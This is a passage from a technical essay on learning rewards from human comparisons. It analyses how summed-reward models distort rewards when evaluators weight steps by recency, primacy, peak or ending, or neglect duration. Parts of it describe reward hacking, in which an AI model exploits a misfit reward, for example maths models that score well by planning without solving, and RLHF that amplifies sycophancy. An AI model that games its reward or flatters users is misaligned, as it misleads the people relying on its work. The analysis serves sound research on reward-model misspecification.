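r̂(x) = (1/H) Σ_t E[V | x_t = x] + constant.

Under this formula, the fitted reward of a step is the average verdict on segments that contain it, taken across the positions it could occupy. If the evaluator sums, E[V | x_t = x] is r(x) plus H − 1 times the average step reward. The second term is the same for every x, so the formula returns r. Applying the formula to other rules, such as recency weighting or the peak rule, only requires computing the expected verdicts.

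Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2020) deliberately use a similar average in *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing*. Their agents receive a reward only after a delay, which makes it hard to tell which actions led to it. They give each step the expected return of the trajectories that include it, which amounts to spreading the return evenly over the steps. The summed-reward model spreads a human evaluator's judgment over the steps in much the same way, whether or not the evaluator weighted the steps equally.

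### What the formula implies about data and accuracy

The evaluator who judges two-step clips by their worst step might also see fair steps, with bad, fair and good steps worth 0, 1 and 2. Improving a step from bad to fair then raises the verdict by 1, but only if the other step is at least fair. If the units are small enough for the approximation to hold, the fitted gap between bad and fair is the share of steps that are fair or good, and the fitted gap between fair and good is the share that are good.

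| Steps in the clips: bad, fair, good | Fitted gap, bad to fair | Fitted gap, fair to good |
|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 10%, 80%, 10% | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 10%, 10%, 80% | 0.90 | 0.80 |

The true reward gaps between good and fair and between fair and bad are both 1. Consider two three-step episodes, "good, good, bad" and "fair, fair, fair", whose true sums are 4 and 3. Two fits that differ only in their clips rank these episodes differently. A reward fitted to the mostly good clips gives them 3.4 and 2.7, which is the right order. A reward fitted to the mostly fair clips gives them 2.0 and 2.7, so an agent would choose the worse episode.

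Testing the fitted reward on new comparisons would not expose this error. The reward fitted to the mostly fair clips ranks the evaluator's preferred clip higher in every pair of two-step clips where the evaluator has a preference. The true reward does worse because it gives "good, bad" and "fair, fair" the same sum, while the evaluator prefers "fair, fair". More generally, the fitted reward has, by definition, the lowest expected loss of all step rewards, including the true one, so the true reward can at best match it on new comparisons from the same source.

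Collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't help either, because it only brings the estimate closer to the fitted reward. The uncertainty estimates from Bayesian methods don't reveal the error. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), a paper on inferring preferences to personalise language models, proves that under mild conditions the estimate converges to the closest Bradley–Terry model even if that model is false. The posterior distribution, which represents the remaining uncertainty, shrinks to the same point, so it can put almost all its probability on a wrong reward.

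Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show when an evaluator's bias must survive in the fitted reward. They study evaluators who favour responses that agree with a user's false belief over responses that correct it, and measure the bias as the average log-odds in favour of agreeing. If a Bradley–Terry model fits the choices exactly, agreeing responses have a higher average reward whenever this bias is positive. If the model is misspecified, this is guaranteed only when the bias exceeds a bound that depends on the model's average error. For example, when all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the average error is 2 percentage points, the bound is 0.02/(0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 0.22. With a smaller bias, agreeing responses may or may not have a higher average reward.

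### Where the approximation fails

The squared error approximates the divergence poorly when evaluators are nearly unanimous. For v = 4 and d = 2, the divergence is 0.07 and the approximation is 0.5, about seven times too large. Both log-odds correspond to confident predictions (98% and 88%), so replacing one with the other barely changes the actual loss. The exact fit therefore depends less on the size of large differences than the least-squares fit does.

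The effect on the fitted reward can be checked in the first row of the last table. With rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and β = 1, solving the exact problem numerically gives gaps of 0.67 and 0.28, close to the predicted 0.67 and 0.33. With rewards of 0, 5 and 10, the formula predicts gaps of 3.3 and 1.7, but the exact gaps are 2.0 and 0.5. The formula still orders the steps correctly, but it understates how much the fit compresses the difference between fair and good.

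Correlated steps cause a different problem. Suppose a step is worth 1 or 0 with equal chances, and the second step of a clip repeats the first 90% of the time. If the evaluator sums, the average verdict on a clip is 1.9 when a given step is worth 1 and 0.1 when that step is worth 0, so the formula gives a gap of 1.8. Fitting the model still gives the correct gap of 1, because the true reward predicts these choices perfectly and no other gap does.

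When steps are correlated, least squares must fit the rewards of all steps jointly, as in a regression with correlated predictors. For each step, the average fitted sum over all the places where it occurs must equal the average verdict over those places, apart from one constant shared by all steps. Neighbouring video frames usually look alike, so for real clips the simple formula can show the direction of a distortion but is unlikely to give its exact size.

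## Evaluators who give more weight to late or early steps

The mildest departure from summing is a weighted sum, V = Σ w_t r_t, in which steps at some positions count more than others. The verdict V is still linear in the step rewards. Whether the summed-reward model recovers something close to the true rewards depends as much on the clips as on the weights. It matters most whether the same state appears early in some clips and late in others.

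*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for reward learning, includes a simulated evaluator that gives more weight to late steps, using recency weighting with g = 0.9. The learning program fits a plain sum. Clips have 50 steps in the walking tasks and 25 in the robot-arm tasks.

| Recency weighting with g = 0.9 | 50-step clips | 25-step clips |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the total weight on the last ten steps | 65% | 70% |
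| Weight of the first step, relative to the last | 0.6% | 8% |

The bias that Lee and colleagues simulate is severe. In a 50-step clip, the last step counts about 175 times as much as the first, compared with about 1.2 times in Lim and colleagues' four-picture sequences. Lee and colleagues chose their value to test learning methods, and they acknowledge that perhaps none of their simulated evaluators matches real people exactly.

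### When each state has its own position

Suppose first that each state occurs at only one position. This happens when evaluators watch whole episodes and the state includes a clock. It also happens when the state contains the whole history, as in a program that writes text word by word, because the length of the text so far determines the position. A clock isn't enough if experimenters cut clips at random, since the same moment of an episode can then open one clip and close another.

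If a state occurs only at position t, the summed-reward model can give it the fitted reward w_t r. The fitted rewards of a segment then add up to V, and the model predicts every choice perfectly.

An evaluator with weights w = (0.5, 1) counts the first of two steps at half its value. Path A has rewards 5 and 0, and path B has rewards 0 and 3. The sums are 5 and 3, so A is better, but the verdicts are 2.5 and 3, so the evaluator picks B 62% of the time. The model fits this by assigning 2.5 to A's first step and 3 to B's second step. An agent that maximises the fitted reward takes path B and gets 2 units less true reward than it would on path A.

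The bias cannot be detected from any number of comparisons, because the choices depend only on the product w_t r, not on the weights and rewards separately. An evaluator who sums and really values those steps at 2.5 and 3 would make the same choices equally often. So would an evaluator with weights (0.25, 1) who values A's first step at 10, in which case choosing B loses 7 units of reward instead of 2.

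The distortion does not change which of two actions is better if they differ only in the reward they bring at one position, because both rewards have the same positive weight. The errors arise when the agent has to trade reward at one time for reward at another. With g = 0.9, a reward that comes ten steps later counts 2.9 times as much, so the agent will give up to 2.9 units now to gain 1 unit then.

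### When clips are cut at random

Now suppose that experimenters cut clips at random from longer runs, so that position reveals nothing about which step is there. If the steps are also independent, the fitted reward is the average verdict over positions, as derived above. When step x is at position t, the expected verdict is w_t r(x) plus a term that does not depend on x. Averaging over positions gives

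r̂(x) = w̄ r(x) + constant,

where w̄ is the mean weight. The fitted reward is just a scaled copy of the true one, so the bias is harmless wherever the constant is.

In the earlier example, w̄ is 0.75. If the evaluator had the same bias but the clips showed the steps worth 5 and 3 equally often at both positions, their fitted rewards would be 3.75 and 2.25 (with a worthless step at zero), and the agent would correctly choose path A.

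The bias still makes learning slower. With independent steps, the best summed reward explains a share

(Σ w_t)² / (H Σ w_t²)

of the variance in the verdicts. For g = 0.9, this is 38% with 50-step clips and 66% with 25-step clips. The rest depends on the order of the steps, which the model cannot represent, so it acts like noise. When the log-odds are small, learning from the 50-step clips takes about 2.7 times as many comparisons as learning from an evaluator who sums and whose verdicts vary as much. For an evaluator who looks only at the last of 50 steps, it takes 50 times as many.

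In the simplest sampling scheme that Lee and colleagues test, the program draws pairs of equal-length clips at random from the agent's past behaviour. A step from the middle of a long episode is about equally likely to appear at any position in a clip, but the first step of an episode can only open a clip and the last step can only close one. With g = 0.9 and H = 50, the last step always has a weight of 1, while a step from the middle has an average weight of 0.2. If reaching a goal ends the episode, the amount by which the goal's reward exceeds the average therefore counts about five times too much.

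Large reward differences cause a separate problem, because the formula for r̂ assumes small log-odds. Suppose that steps worth 0, 1 and 10 are equally common, and that the evaluator judges two-step clips by the last step alone, with β = 1. The formula predicts fitted rewards of 0, 0.5 and 5, but the exact numerical solution is 0, 0.40 and 1.49. The order is right, but the fitted rewards add up to slightly more for four steps worth 1 than for one step worth 10 and three worth 0, although the true sums are 4 and 10.

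The compression occurs because the evaluator almost always prefers a clip that ends in a 10, however the clip began. Clips with a 10 in them lose whenever the 10 came first, and the model can fit those losses only by giving the 10 a modest value. If the evaluator summed, the model would recover 0, 1 and 10 exactly, even at these stakes. The late-favouring evaluator in *B-Pref* makes no random errors, which is the limiting case of high stakes, so the reassuring result for small log-odds does not automatically apply to it.

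### When steps predict one another

Successive steps of real behaviour are rarely independent. A robot reaches for an object before grabbing it, and a car slows down before it stops. The model can therefore use one step to predict when the rewards of other steps will come.

To write this down, give each possible step an indicator for each position, equal to 1 if the step occurs there and 0 otherwise. Let C_st be the matrix of covariances between the indicators at position s and those at position t. Treat r and r̂ as columns with one entry per possible step. For small log-odds, the fitted reward solves

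(Σ_s,t C_st) r̂ = (Σ_s,t w_t C_st) r.

These are the normal equations of a least-squares regression. The left side is the covariance between each step's count in a clip and the clip's fitted sum, and the right side is the covariance between the same count and the verdict. If the two sides differed for some step, changing that step's fitted reward would improve the fit. As before, equal-length clips leave a constant undetermined.

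Both earlier results follow from these equations. If steps are independent and identically distributed across positions, only the terms with s = t remain, and r̂ = w̄ r up to a constant. If each state occurs at only one position t, setting r̂ = w_t r makes the fitted sum equal to the verdict, so both sides of the equations agree.

To find out which states gain and which lose, split the verdict into two parts:

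V = w̄ G + Σ (w_t − w̄) r_t.

The first part is a scaled sum, which the model reproduces exactly. The second is a timing bonus, which is positive under recency weighting when the good steps come late. The model cannot represent timing, so it predicts the bonus from how many times each state occurs. Under recency weighting, this raises the learned reward of states that tend to come before good steps or after bad ones, and lowers it for states that tend to come after good steps or before bad ones. Primacy weighting has the opposite effect.

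Consider a robot that repeats the cycle idle, idle, reach, grab. Grabbing is worth 2, and the other steps are worth 0. Cutting two-step clips at random produces four clips equally often: idle–idle, idle–reach, reach–grab and grab–idle. An evaluator with weights (0.5, 1) gives them verdicts of 0, 0, 2 and 1. The fitted reward for reaching is the average verdict on the two clips that contain it minus the average on the two that do not, or 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The same calculation for grabbing gives 1.5 − 0 = 1.5. (This shortcut works because the number of reaches and the number of grabs are uncorrelated across the four clips.)

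| Weights on the two steps | Idle | Reach | Grab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 (sum) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5, 1 (recency) | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0, 1 (last step only) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0.5 (primacy) | 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1, 0 (first step only) | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Recency weighting makes reaching appear valuable even though it is worth nothing in itself, because the clips that show the robot reaching include the one that ends with a grab. Solving the exact problem for the second row gives 0.48 and 1.46, close to the values in the table.

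In practice, the agent may pursue the preparation for its own sake. Suppose the robot has to idle for two steps after every grab but can keep reaching indefinitely. If the evaluator judged by the last step, endless reaching has a fitted reward of 1 per step, compared with 0.5 for the normal cycle, so the robot would never grab anything. No clip shows two reaches in a row, so no comparison in the data corrects the error. Primacy weighting has the reverse effect. In the bottom row, the penalty for reaching cancels the reward for grabbing, so the robot gains nothing over idling.

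These distortions depend on the clips having a direction in time. If every clip were as likely to occur backwards as forwards, a state would come before good steps as often as after them. For weights that rise linearly, the timing bonus would then be uncorrelated with every count, and r̂ would again be w̄ r. Geometric weights would still leave some distortion, though less, because they are not symmetric about their mean. Clips of aimless behaviour may come close to meeting this condition, but clips of an agent pursuing a goal do not.

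### When only the last step counts

The last-step rule, the extreme case of recency weighting, is most damaging when evaluators compare full episodes. If a state never comes last in an episode, its true reward does not affect any choice, so the data do not constrain it.

For example, suppose a delivery robot can reach the door by walking around a flower bed or straight through it, and every episode ends at the door or somewhere else outside the bed. An evaluator who looks only at where the robot ended up is indifferent between the two routes. The evaluator's comparisons would be the same whether the true reward for trampling the flowers was −5 or −5,000. The summed-reward model can fit these comparisons perfectly with a reward of zero for trampling, and an agent trained on that reward will go through the bed whenever that route is slightly quicker.

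If clips were cut at random, some would end in the flower bed, and the same evaluator would mark those down. The reward for trampling would then affect the choices, although correlations between steps could still distort its fitted value.

### Favouring early steps is discounting

Under primacy weighting, step t has weight g^(t−1), so the weighted sum of rewards is a discounted return with discount factor g. An evaluator who favours early steps therefore acts like someone who discounts the future. The summed-reward model uses a discount factor of 1, so the harm from applying it to this evaluator is the harm from assuming the wrong discount factor.

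*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) considers any model that predicts data from a reward and a discount factor, and whose predictions do not change under potential shaping of the reward with that discount factor. It proves that if the data come from the same kind of process with a different discount factor, however close, a program that uses the model cannot guarantee a reward with the right optimal policies. The only exception is an environment in which actions do not affect the next state.

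The proof relies on the fact that shaping with one discount factor cancels out only for an evaluator who uses that factor. Suppose an agent can end an episode in one step with a reward of 0, or take two steps with rewards b and c. The evaluator discounts at 0.9, but the true objective is the undiscounted sum. Adding 0.9x to b and subtracting x from c is potential shaping with Φ = x in the middle state. This does not change the evaluator's verdict, but it changes the sum by −0.1x.

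| x | b | c | Verdict on the two-step path | True sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 10 | 9 | −9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 100 | 90 | −99 | 0.9 | −9 |

In every row, the evaluator prefers the longer path 71% of the time. Under the summed-reward model, this means the path is worth 0.9 more than leaving at once, so the agent takes it. This choice is right in the first row, makes no difference in the second and loses 9 units in the third. Adding to the program the fact that the evaluator discounts at 0.9 would not help, because the evaluator's choices are identical under all three rewards.

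To extend this to any environment that responds to the agent's actions, Skalse and Abate shape the reward with a potential that is x at a single state, which the agent can visit more or less often, and zero elsewhere. If the shaping uses factor γ₁ and the true return uses γ₂, the value of each policy changes by (γ₁ − γ₂)x times its discounted number of visits to that state, plus a term that is the same for all policies. If x is large enough, whether positive or negative, this change outweighs everything else in the reward.

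Skalse and Abate later proved that the result holds no matter what third discount factor the user applies when judging the final policy. One experiment can easily involve several discount factors. In *B-Pref*, the agents discount at 0.99 and the reward model does not discount, so a human evaluator with a discount factor of 0.9 would add a third.

Recency weighting fits the same pattern. Each step counts 1/g times as much as the one before, so it is like a discount factor above 1, or 1.11 when g = 0.9. The theorem does not cover factors above 1, but the cancellation still works in finite episodes. When each state keeps to one position, it works for any positive weights. Replacing r by

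r + (w_(t+1)/w_t) Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

leaves every verdict unchanged if Φ is zero at the start and end of every episode. If a state can occur at several positions, the ratio w_(t+1)/w_t has to be the same at all of them, which is only true of geometric weights.

People's weights may not be geometric. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) notes extensive behavioural evidence that people discount hyperbolically, with weights that fall steeply at first and then more slowly, such as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. It shows that demonstrations by such agents generally do not give enough information to find the right optimal policy. This result is about demonstrations, so it suggests, but does not prove, that comparisons have a similar problem.

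### Which comparisons the theorem covers

Skalse and Abate's 2023 theorem applies to any kind of data that meets its condition, though they wrote mainly about programs that learn from demonstrations. Comparisons of clips do not meet the condition. Undiscounted potential shaping changes the sum of a clip by Φ at the state where the clip ends minus Φ at the state where it begins. Two clips usually begin and end in different states, so shaping changes the difference between their sums and therefore the choice probabilities.

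The theorem therefore does not rule out learning a good reward from clips when the evaluator discounts. With randomly cut clips, independent steps and small log-odds, the fitted reward is a scaled copy of the true one, whatever the discount factor. Clips can mislead, as in the reaching robot example, but the cause there is the correlation between steps.

By contrast, if all episodes run from an initial state to a terminal state, where Φ is zero, comparisons of full episodes cannot reveal shaping that has the same Φ at every initial state, as Skalse and colleagues showed. The theorem requires slightly more, namely invariance to all potential shaping. However, Skalse and Abate point out that their argument needs only invariance to shaping whose potential is zero at the initial states, provided that the agent has some control over its visits to another state. Full-episode comparisons satisfy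 this weaker condition. Skalse and Abate's framework allows a discount factor of exactly 1, so it includes the undiscounted sum.

When episodes stop after a fixed number of steps, wherever the agent is, Φ at the final state no longer has to be zero and may differ between episodes. If the state includes a clock, Φ can be zero whenever time runs out, and the argument still holds. Without a clock, such episodes behave like long clips.

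Experimenters who suspect that evaluators favour early or late steps have a reason to show them clips from many points in an episode instead of whole episodes. Whole episodes give the summed-reward model more freedom to fit the biased judgments by distorting the reward, so the resulting perfect fit is not evidence that the reward is right.

### How much the worst case matters

The 2023 theorem requires the optimal policies to be exactly right, which is demanding. At the time, Skalse and Abate presumed that two nearly equal discount factors would lead to similar policies. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that even this is not guaranteed. Their distance between rewards is 0 if the rewards rank all policies the same way, 1 if they rank them in opposite ways and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. For models that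 are invariant to potential shaping, no error in the discount factor is small enough to guarantee a distance below 0.5.

The proof covers demonstrated behaviour and discount factors below 1, so it does not directly cover an evaluator who compares episodes or a model that sums without discounting. The mechanism is the same as in the table above, though, and the table shows that the worst case requires large rewards that nearly cancel. To lose 9 units, the rewards have to be as large as 90 and −99. If the evaluator discounted at 0.99 instead of 0.9, the same verdict and the same loss would require rewards of 981 and −990. A smaller error in the discount factor is therefore just as harmful only if the rewards can be correspondingly larger.

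Ruling out such rewards in advance would weaken the result. Skalse and Abate give the example of rewards that are nonzero for only one transition. No two of these differ by potential shaping, so the proof fails. They add that the discount factor does not affect which policies are optimal for these rewards, but this is not always true when outcomes are random. Suppose the only reward comes from opening a door, and the agent can choose between a quick route that reaches it in 1 step with 90% probability and a slow route that always reaches it in 20 steps. The quick route is better with a discount factor of 0.9, but the slow route is better without discounting.

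Limiting the size of the rewards helps more in short episodes than in long ones. If every step reward lies between −1 and 1, an evaluator with weights (1, 0.9) misjudges a two-step episode by at most 0.1, so choosing the wrong one of two such episodes loses at most 0.2 in total reward. Over 50 steps, the small errors add up. Suppose one episode earns 1 on each of its first 10 steps and nothing afterwards, while another earns nothing on the first 10 and 1 on each of the remaining 40. Their sums are 10 and 40, but an evaluator with primacy weighting at g = 0.9 values them at 6.5 and 3.4. The evaluator picks the first episode about 96% of the time, and an agent that learned from such choices could give up 30 units of reward even though no step reward exceeds 1.

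## Evaluators who judge by the peak and ignore duration

Under the peak rule, only the best step in a clip affects the verdict, whereas every step has some effect under recency or primacy weighting. Even a program given the evaluator's rule and unlimited comparisons cannot recover the reward of a step that is never the best one in a clip.

### Costs that a peak verdict hides

Suppose a kitchen robot gets a reward of 3 for plating a dish, 0 for wiping the counter and −2 for spilling soup. The evaluator compares two-step clips, and every clip with a spill also shows the robot plating a dish.

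| Clip | Sum | Best step | Peak-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| plate, wipe | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| plate, spill | 1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| wipe, wipe | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An evaluator who judges by the best step chooses between the first two clips at random, and would do the same if the penalty for a spill were 2,000. The comparisons only limit the reward for spilling to at most the lowest verdict on any clip that contains a spill, which is 3 here. Every value below that limit fits the comparisons equally well.

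The ceilings form a reward that fits all the comparisons. No step's ceiling exceeds the verdict on any clip that contains it, and the ceiling of a clip's best step is at least that step's true reward, which is the verdict. So the highest ceiling in a clip always equals the verdict. Under this reward, spilling is worth as much as plating, so we cannot even conclude from the comparisons that spilling is bad. If a spill lowers the true reward by 2,000, an agent trained on the ceilings loses that much each time it takes a shortcut that causes a spill.

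Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the options are close in value from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. Both lead to choices near 50–50, and a Bradley–Terry model treats both as a small difference in reward. Xing's evaluators miss differences that take effort to notice. A peak evaluator may notice the spill and still give it no weight, but both kinds of evaluator make choices that look the same.

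The problem is worst when every episode ends in success. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, study programs that learn from one score per episode. They measure how much information a scoring rule loses by comparing pairs of candidate rewards. For each pair, they divide the mean squared difference between the step rewards, summed over the steps, by the mean squared difference between the resulting scores. Their coefficient is the largest such ratio over all pairs. It can be infinite for the best-step rule. If the last step of every episode is worth 1 and all earlier steps are worth less, every episode scores 1, whatever the earlier steps are worth.

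### What the last step and random cuts restore

An evaluator who uses the peak-end rule prefers "plate, wipe" to "plate, spill" with log-odds of 1. This is half the true gap of 2, so a program that is given the rule and told that plating is the peak of both clips can double the log-odds to recover the gap. Under this rule, a step's reward stays hidden only if the step is never the best and never the last. But if evaluators watch whole episodes, few kinds of step come last, and a spill halfway through still doesn't affect their preferences.

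Cutting clips at random lets more steps appear last in a clip, but the first H − 1 steps of an episode cannot end a full clip of H steps. Negative rewards in those steps can therefore go undetected if the same state-action pairs never recur later.

Random cuts also help when the evaluator ignores the ending, because some clips leave out the plating. The clip "spill, wipe" has a verdict of 0, which lowers the upper bound on the reward for spilling from 3 to 0. Only "spill, spill" has a verdict of −2 and reveals the penalty. In general, the size of a penalty affects the verdict only in clips that contain nothing better.

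Clips whose best step is a bad one can be very rare. Let F(r) be the share of steps worth at most r, and suppose the steps are independent. Among clips of H steps that contain a step worth r, the share in which no other step is better is F(r)^(H−1). If a third of all steps are of the worst kind, the share for those steps is 1 in 81 for five-step clips and about 1 in 20,000 for ten-step clips. Real steps are correlated, which makes these clips more common. For example, a robot may lie on the floor long enough to fill a whole clip, and the evaluator will mark that clip down. Brief bad steps that occur next to something good are the hardest to detect.

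### Fitting a sum to peak verdicts

The summed-reward model does not leave these costs undetermined. It assigns them a definite value that is usually much too small. With independent steps and small log-odds, the fitted reward of a step is the average verdict on clips that contain it. Let M be the best of the other H − 1 steps. The verdict is then the larger of r(x) and M, wherever x occurs in the clip, so

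r̂(x) = E[max(r(x), M)] + constant.

A slight increase in r(x) raises the verdict by the same amount if M is at most r(x), and otherwise has no effect. The slope of the fitted reward at r is therefore the probability that M ≤ r, which is F(r)^(H−1) again. The slope is never negative, so the fit keeps the steps in the right order. But the slope is close to zero for low rewards and reaches 1 only at the highest reward, so the fit nearly erases the differences between bad steps.

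For example, suppose that clips have five steps and that each step is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 1. For any given step, the best of the other four is worth −10 with probability 1/81, 0 with probability 15/81 and 1 with probability 65/81.

| Step | Verdict if M = −10 | Verdict if M = 0 | Verdict if M = 1 | Average verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −10 | 0 | 1 | 55/81 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 65/81 |
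| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 81/81 |

The true gaps between the neighbouring rewards −10, 0 and 1 are 10 and 1, but the fitted gaps are 10/81 and 16/81. The agent therefore prefers a step worth 1 followed by a step worth −10 to two steps worth 0. The first pair's fitted sum is higher by 6/81, although its true sum is lower by 9.

These gaps, which are in the units of the original rewards, assume that β is small. With β = 0.02, the log-odds never exceed 0.22. Xing proves that when each item has its own score, the error of the least-squares approximation shrinks with the cube of the largest log-odds. With β = 1, the log-odds can reach 11 and the approximation fails. The gaps are then about 0.015 and 0.185, so one step worth 1 makes up for about twelve steps worth −10, which is even worse for the agent. Evaluators almost always reject a clip made up entirely of −10s, and they would reject it almost as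 often if those steps were worth −5, so the size of the loss hardly affects their choices.

The result also depends on the clip length, H. When β is small, one step worth 1 makes up for 2^(H−1)/10 steps worth −10. That number is 0.8 for four-step clips, so the agent still avoids the bad trade, but it is 1.6 for five-step clips and about 51 for ten-step clips.

Even without large losses, the fitted reward favours sequences with high peaks over steady ones, because its slope rises with r. If step rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then F(r) = r and the fitted reward is r^H/H plus a constant. With five-step clips, a step worth 1 counts as much as 32 steps worth 0.5, measured relative to a step worth 0. An agent choosing between 30 steps worth 0.5 each and one step worth 1 followed by 29 worth 0 therefore picks the second, giving up 14 units of reward.

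Evaluators who also consider the ending do much less damage, provided that the clips are cut at random. A step has a 1 in H chance of coming last, so under the peak-end rule

r̂(x) = ½ E[max(r(x), M)] + r(x)/(2H) + constant.

In the example with −10, 0 and 1, the fitted gaps become 1.06 and 0.20. The agent now refuses to accept a −10 in exchange for a single 1, but it would still accept one for six 1s, a net loss of 4. The slope is between 1/(2H) and (H + 1)/(2H), so a unit of reward at the bottom of the scale counts at least 1/(H + 1) times as much as a unit at the top, whereas under the pure peak rule it can count for almost nothing.

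### The signal fades as the agent improves

Suppose each step is either good, worth 1, or dull, worth 0, and let p be the share of good steps. Replacing a dull step with a good one changes the peak only if the other H − 1 steps are all dull. The fitted advantage of a good step is therefore (1 − p)^(H−1).

The summed reward also explains a shrinking share of the variance in the evaluator's verdicts. That share equals the probability that a clip with at least one good step has exactly one. The last column of the table gives the number of comparisons needed from an evaluator with β = 1 before the estimated advantage is two standard errors above zero.

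| Share of good steps (H = 5) | Fitted advantage | Variance explained | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.66 | 80% | about 40 |
| 50% | 0.06 | 16% | about 1,600 |
| 90% | 0.0001 | 0.05% | about 2 billion |

Reward-learning programs often collect comparisons while the agent is still training. As the agent gets better, almost every clip contains a good step, and the evaluator has no reason to prefer one clip to another. The most informative comparisons are then those from early in training, when good steps were rare, and a program that discards them may lose what it has learned.

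With only two kinds of step and episodes of equal length, a smaller advantage does not change the optimal policy. It causes problems when the learned reward has estimation error or when the designer adds anything on a fixed scale to it. Suppose each good step uses extra energy, so the designer subtracts a penalty of 0.01. At p = 50% the fitted advantage of 0.06 exceeds this penalty, but at 90% the advantage is smaller than the penalty, and the agent stops taking good steps.

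### Judging by the worst step

The results are reversed for an evaluator who judges by the worst step. The fitted reward is E[min(r(x), m)] plus a constant, where m is the worst of the other steps, and its slope at r is the probability that m ≥ r. The fit now flattens high rewards. If steps worth 10, 0 and −1 are equally common in five-step clips, the agent prefers two steps worth 0 to one worth 10 and one worth −1, and loses 9 units of reward. Likewise, the comparisons cannot be used to measure the size of a benefit that always occurs alongside something worse.

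Improvement also has the opposite effect. The fitted penalty for a dull step is p^(H−1), which rises from 0.0001 when 10% of steps are good to 0.66 when 90% are. An evaluator who judges by the worst moment therefore provides little information about an agent that often makes mistakes and much more about one that rarely does.

Ren and Xie prove that the early stage of learning can be hard even for a program that is given the rule. In their example, an episode consists of H choices, each between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0. The episode scores 1 only if every choice is right, which is the worst-step rule for rewards of 0 and 1. Like a combination lock, it gives no sign of partial progress. If the recorded episodes come from random choices, a fraction 2^(−H) of them score 1. With 20 choices, a program needs at least 262,144 scored episodes to guarantee an expected success rate within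 1/8 of the best. When the score is the sum of the step rewards, the number of episodes needed grows roughly with the fourth power of H instead of exponentially.

Under the peak rule, the evaluator judges an episode by its best step, so every episode in the same example scores 1 except the one in which all the choices are wrong. A program would have to come across that episode to find out which actions are right. Comparing two episodes does not help, because the comparison gives no more information than their two scores would.

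Sometimes the worst step matters most, as in a mathematical proof, which fails if one step is wrong. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained language models to solve mathematics problems, with a second model scoring each step of the reasoning. Programs that use such scores to choose between finished solutions commonly rate each solution by its lowest-scoring step, but reinforcement learning normally adds the scores. In one training example, the first three steps set out a plan and scored highly, but the solution that followed contained mistakes. Training on the summed scores made the planning steps more likely and the faulty solution steps less likely. The model could then score well by planning without solving the problem.

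In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, training on the sum of step scores collapsed almost immediately, while training on the minimum matched the performance of training on checked final answers in about 30% as many training steps. The step scores came from labels on individual steps, so the collapse came from maximising a sum when the goal was a minimum, not from fitting a sum to people's overall verdicts.

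### The cold-water experiment

Evaluators who judge by the peak can also ignore how long an experience lasts. *When More Pain is Preferred to Less* reports a cold-water experiment in which 32 male students went through two painful trials, one with each hand, in varying order. In the short trial, they held one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to about 15 °C, a temperature most of them still found painful. The experimenters told them to expect a third trial and let them choose which of the first two to repeat.

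Of the 32 students, 22 (69%) chose the long trial, although the short one would have minimised their pain. The students had reported their discomfort throughout on a scale from 0 to 14. It was about 8.4 after 60 seconds in both trials and fell by an average of 2.65 during the long trial's extra half-minute. Among the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least 2 points, 17 chose the long trial. The other 11 split almost evenly, as the peak-end rule predicts for people who felt no relief. In a replication without the discomfort reports, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial.

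Most of the students knew which trial had lasted longer, but this had little effect on their choice. The researchers doubt that anyone would have kept a hand in the water if offered a dry towel after 60 seconds, and call the preference a mistake.

A summed-reward model fitted to these choices gives the extra pain a positive reward when it should be negative. The first 60 seconds are the same in both trials, so their rewards cancel. The log-odds of choosing the long trial are ln(22/10) = 0.79, which the model must attribute entirely to the extra 30 seconds. If the model spreads this value evenly, each second of the milder pain has a reward of +0.026.

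An agent that controlled the water would then keep the person's hand in it for as long as possible, because an hour at 15 °C would add 95 to the fitted return. The students' choices do not imply that they would want this. Under the peak-end rule, the milder ending improves the overall rating once, and staying longer at the same temperature adds nothing. The summed-reward model can represent that improvement only as a reward for every second.

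More data on longer trials would reduce the error in the fitted reward but would not correct its sign. Suppose experimenters also tested a version with 300 extra seconds, and 69% of people again preferred it. A least-squares fit to both versions gives +0.003 per second. The fitted reward stays positive as long as people prefer the longer trial at every length tested.

*Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* (Armitage, 2025) describes a randomised trial in which doctors deliberately extended some patients' colonoscopies by leaving the instrument still for a short time at the end. These patients remembered the procedure as less unpleasant and were more likely to return for another. The extra discomfort may therefore have been worthwhile, but its benefit came from later check-ups rather than from the added minutes themselves. Armitage objects that patients could not give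 fully informed consent unless doctors told them about the extension, and telling them might spoil the effect.

An earlier colonoscopy study, summarised in *When More Pain is Preferred to Less*, is closer to reward learning because it included observers. The procedures lasted between 4 and 69 minutes, and their length had no significant effect on patients' later ratings. The doctor and nurse present also rated each patient's overall discomfort. Their ratings too depended mainly on the worst and final moments, and were unrelated to duration. Duration neglect can therefore affect people who judge someone else's experience, as evaluators of an agent do.

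### When the agent decides to stop

Duration neglect matters most when the agent can decide how long an episode lasts. That decision depends on the constant added to each step's reward, which comparisons of equal-length clips leave undetermined. If the evaluator sums reward over time, comparing clips of different lengths reveals the constant.

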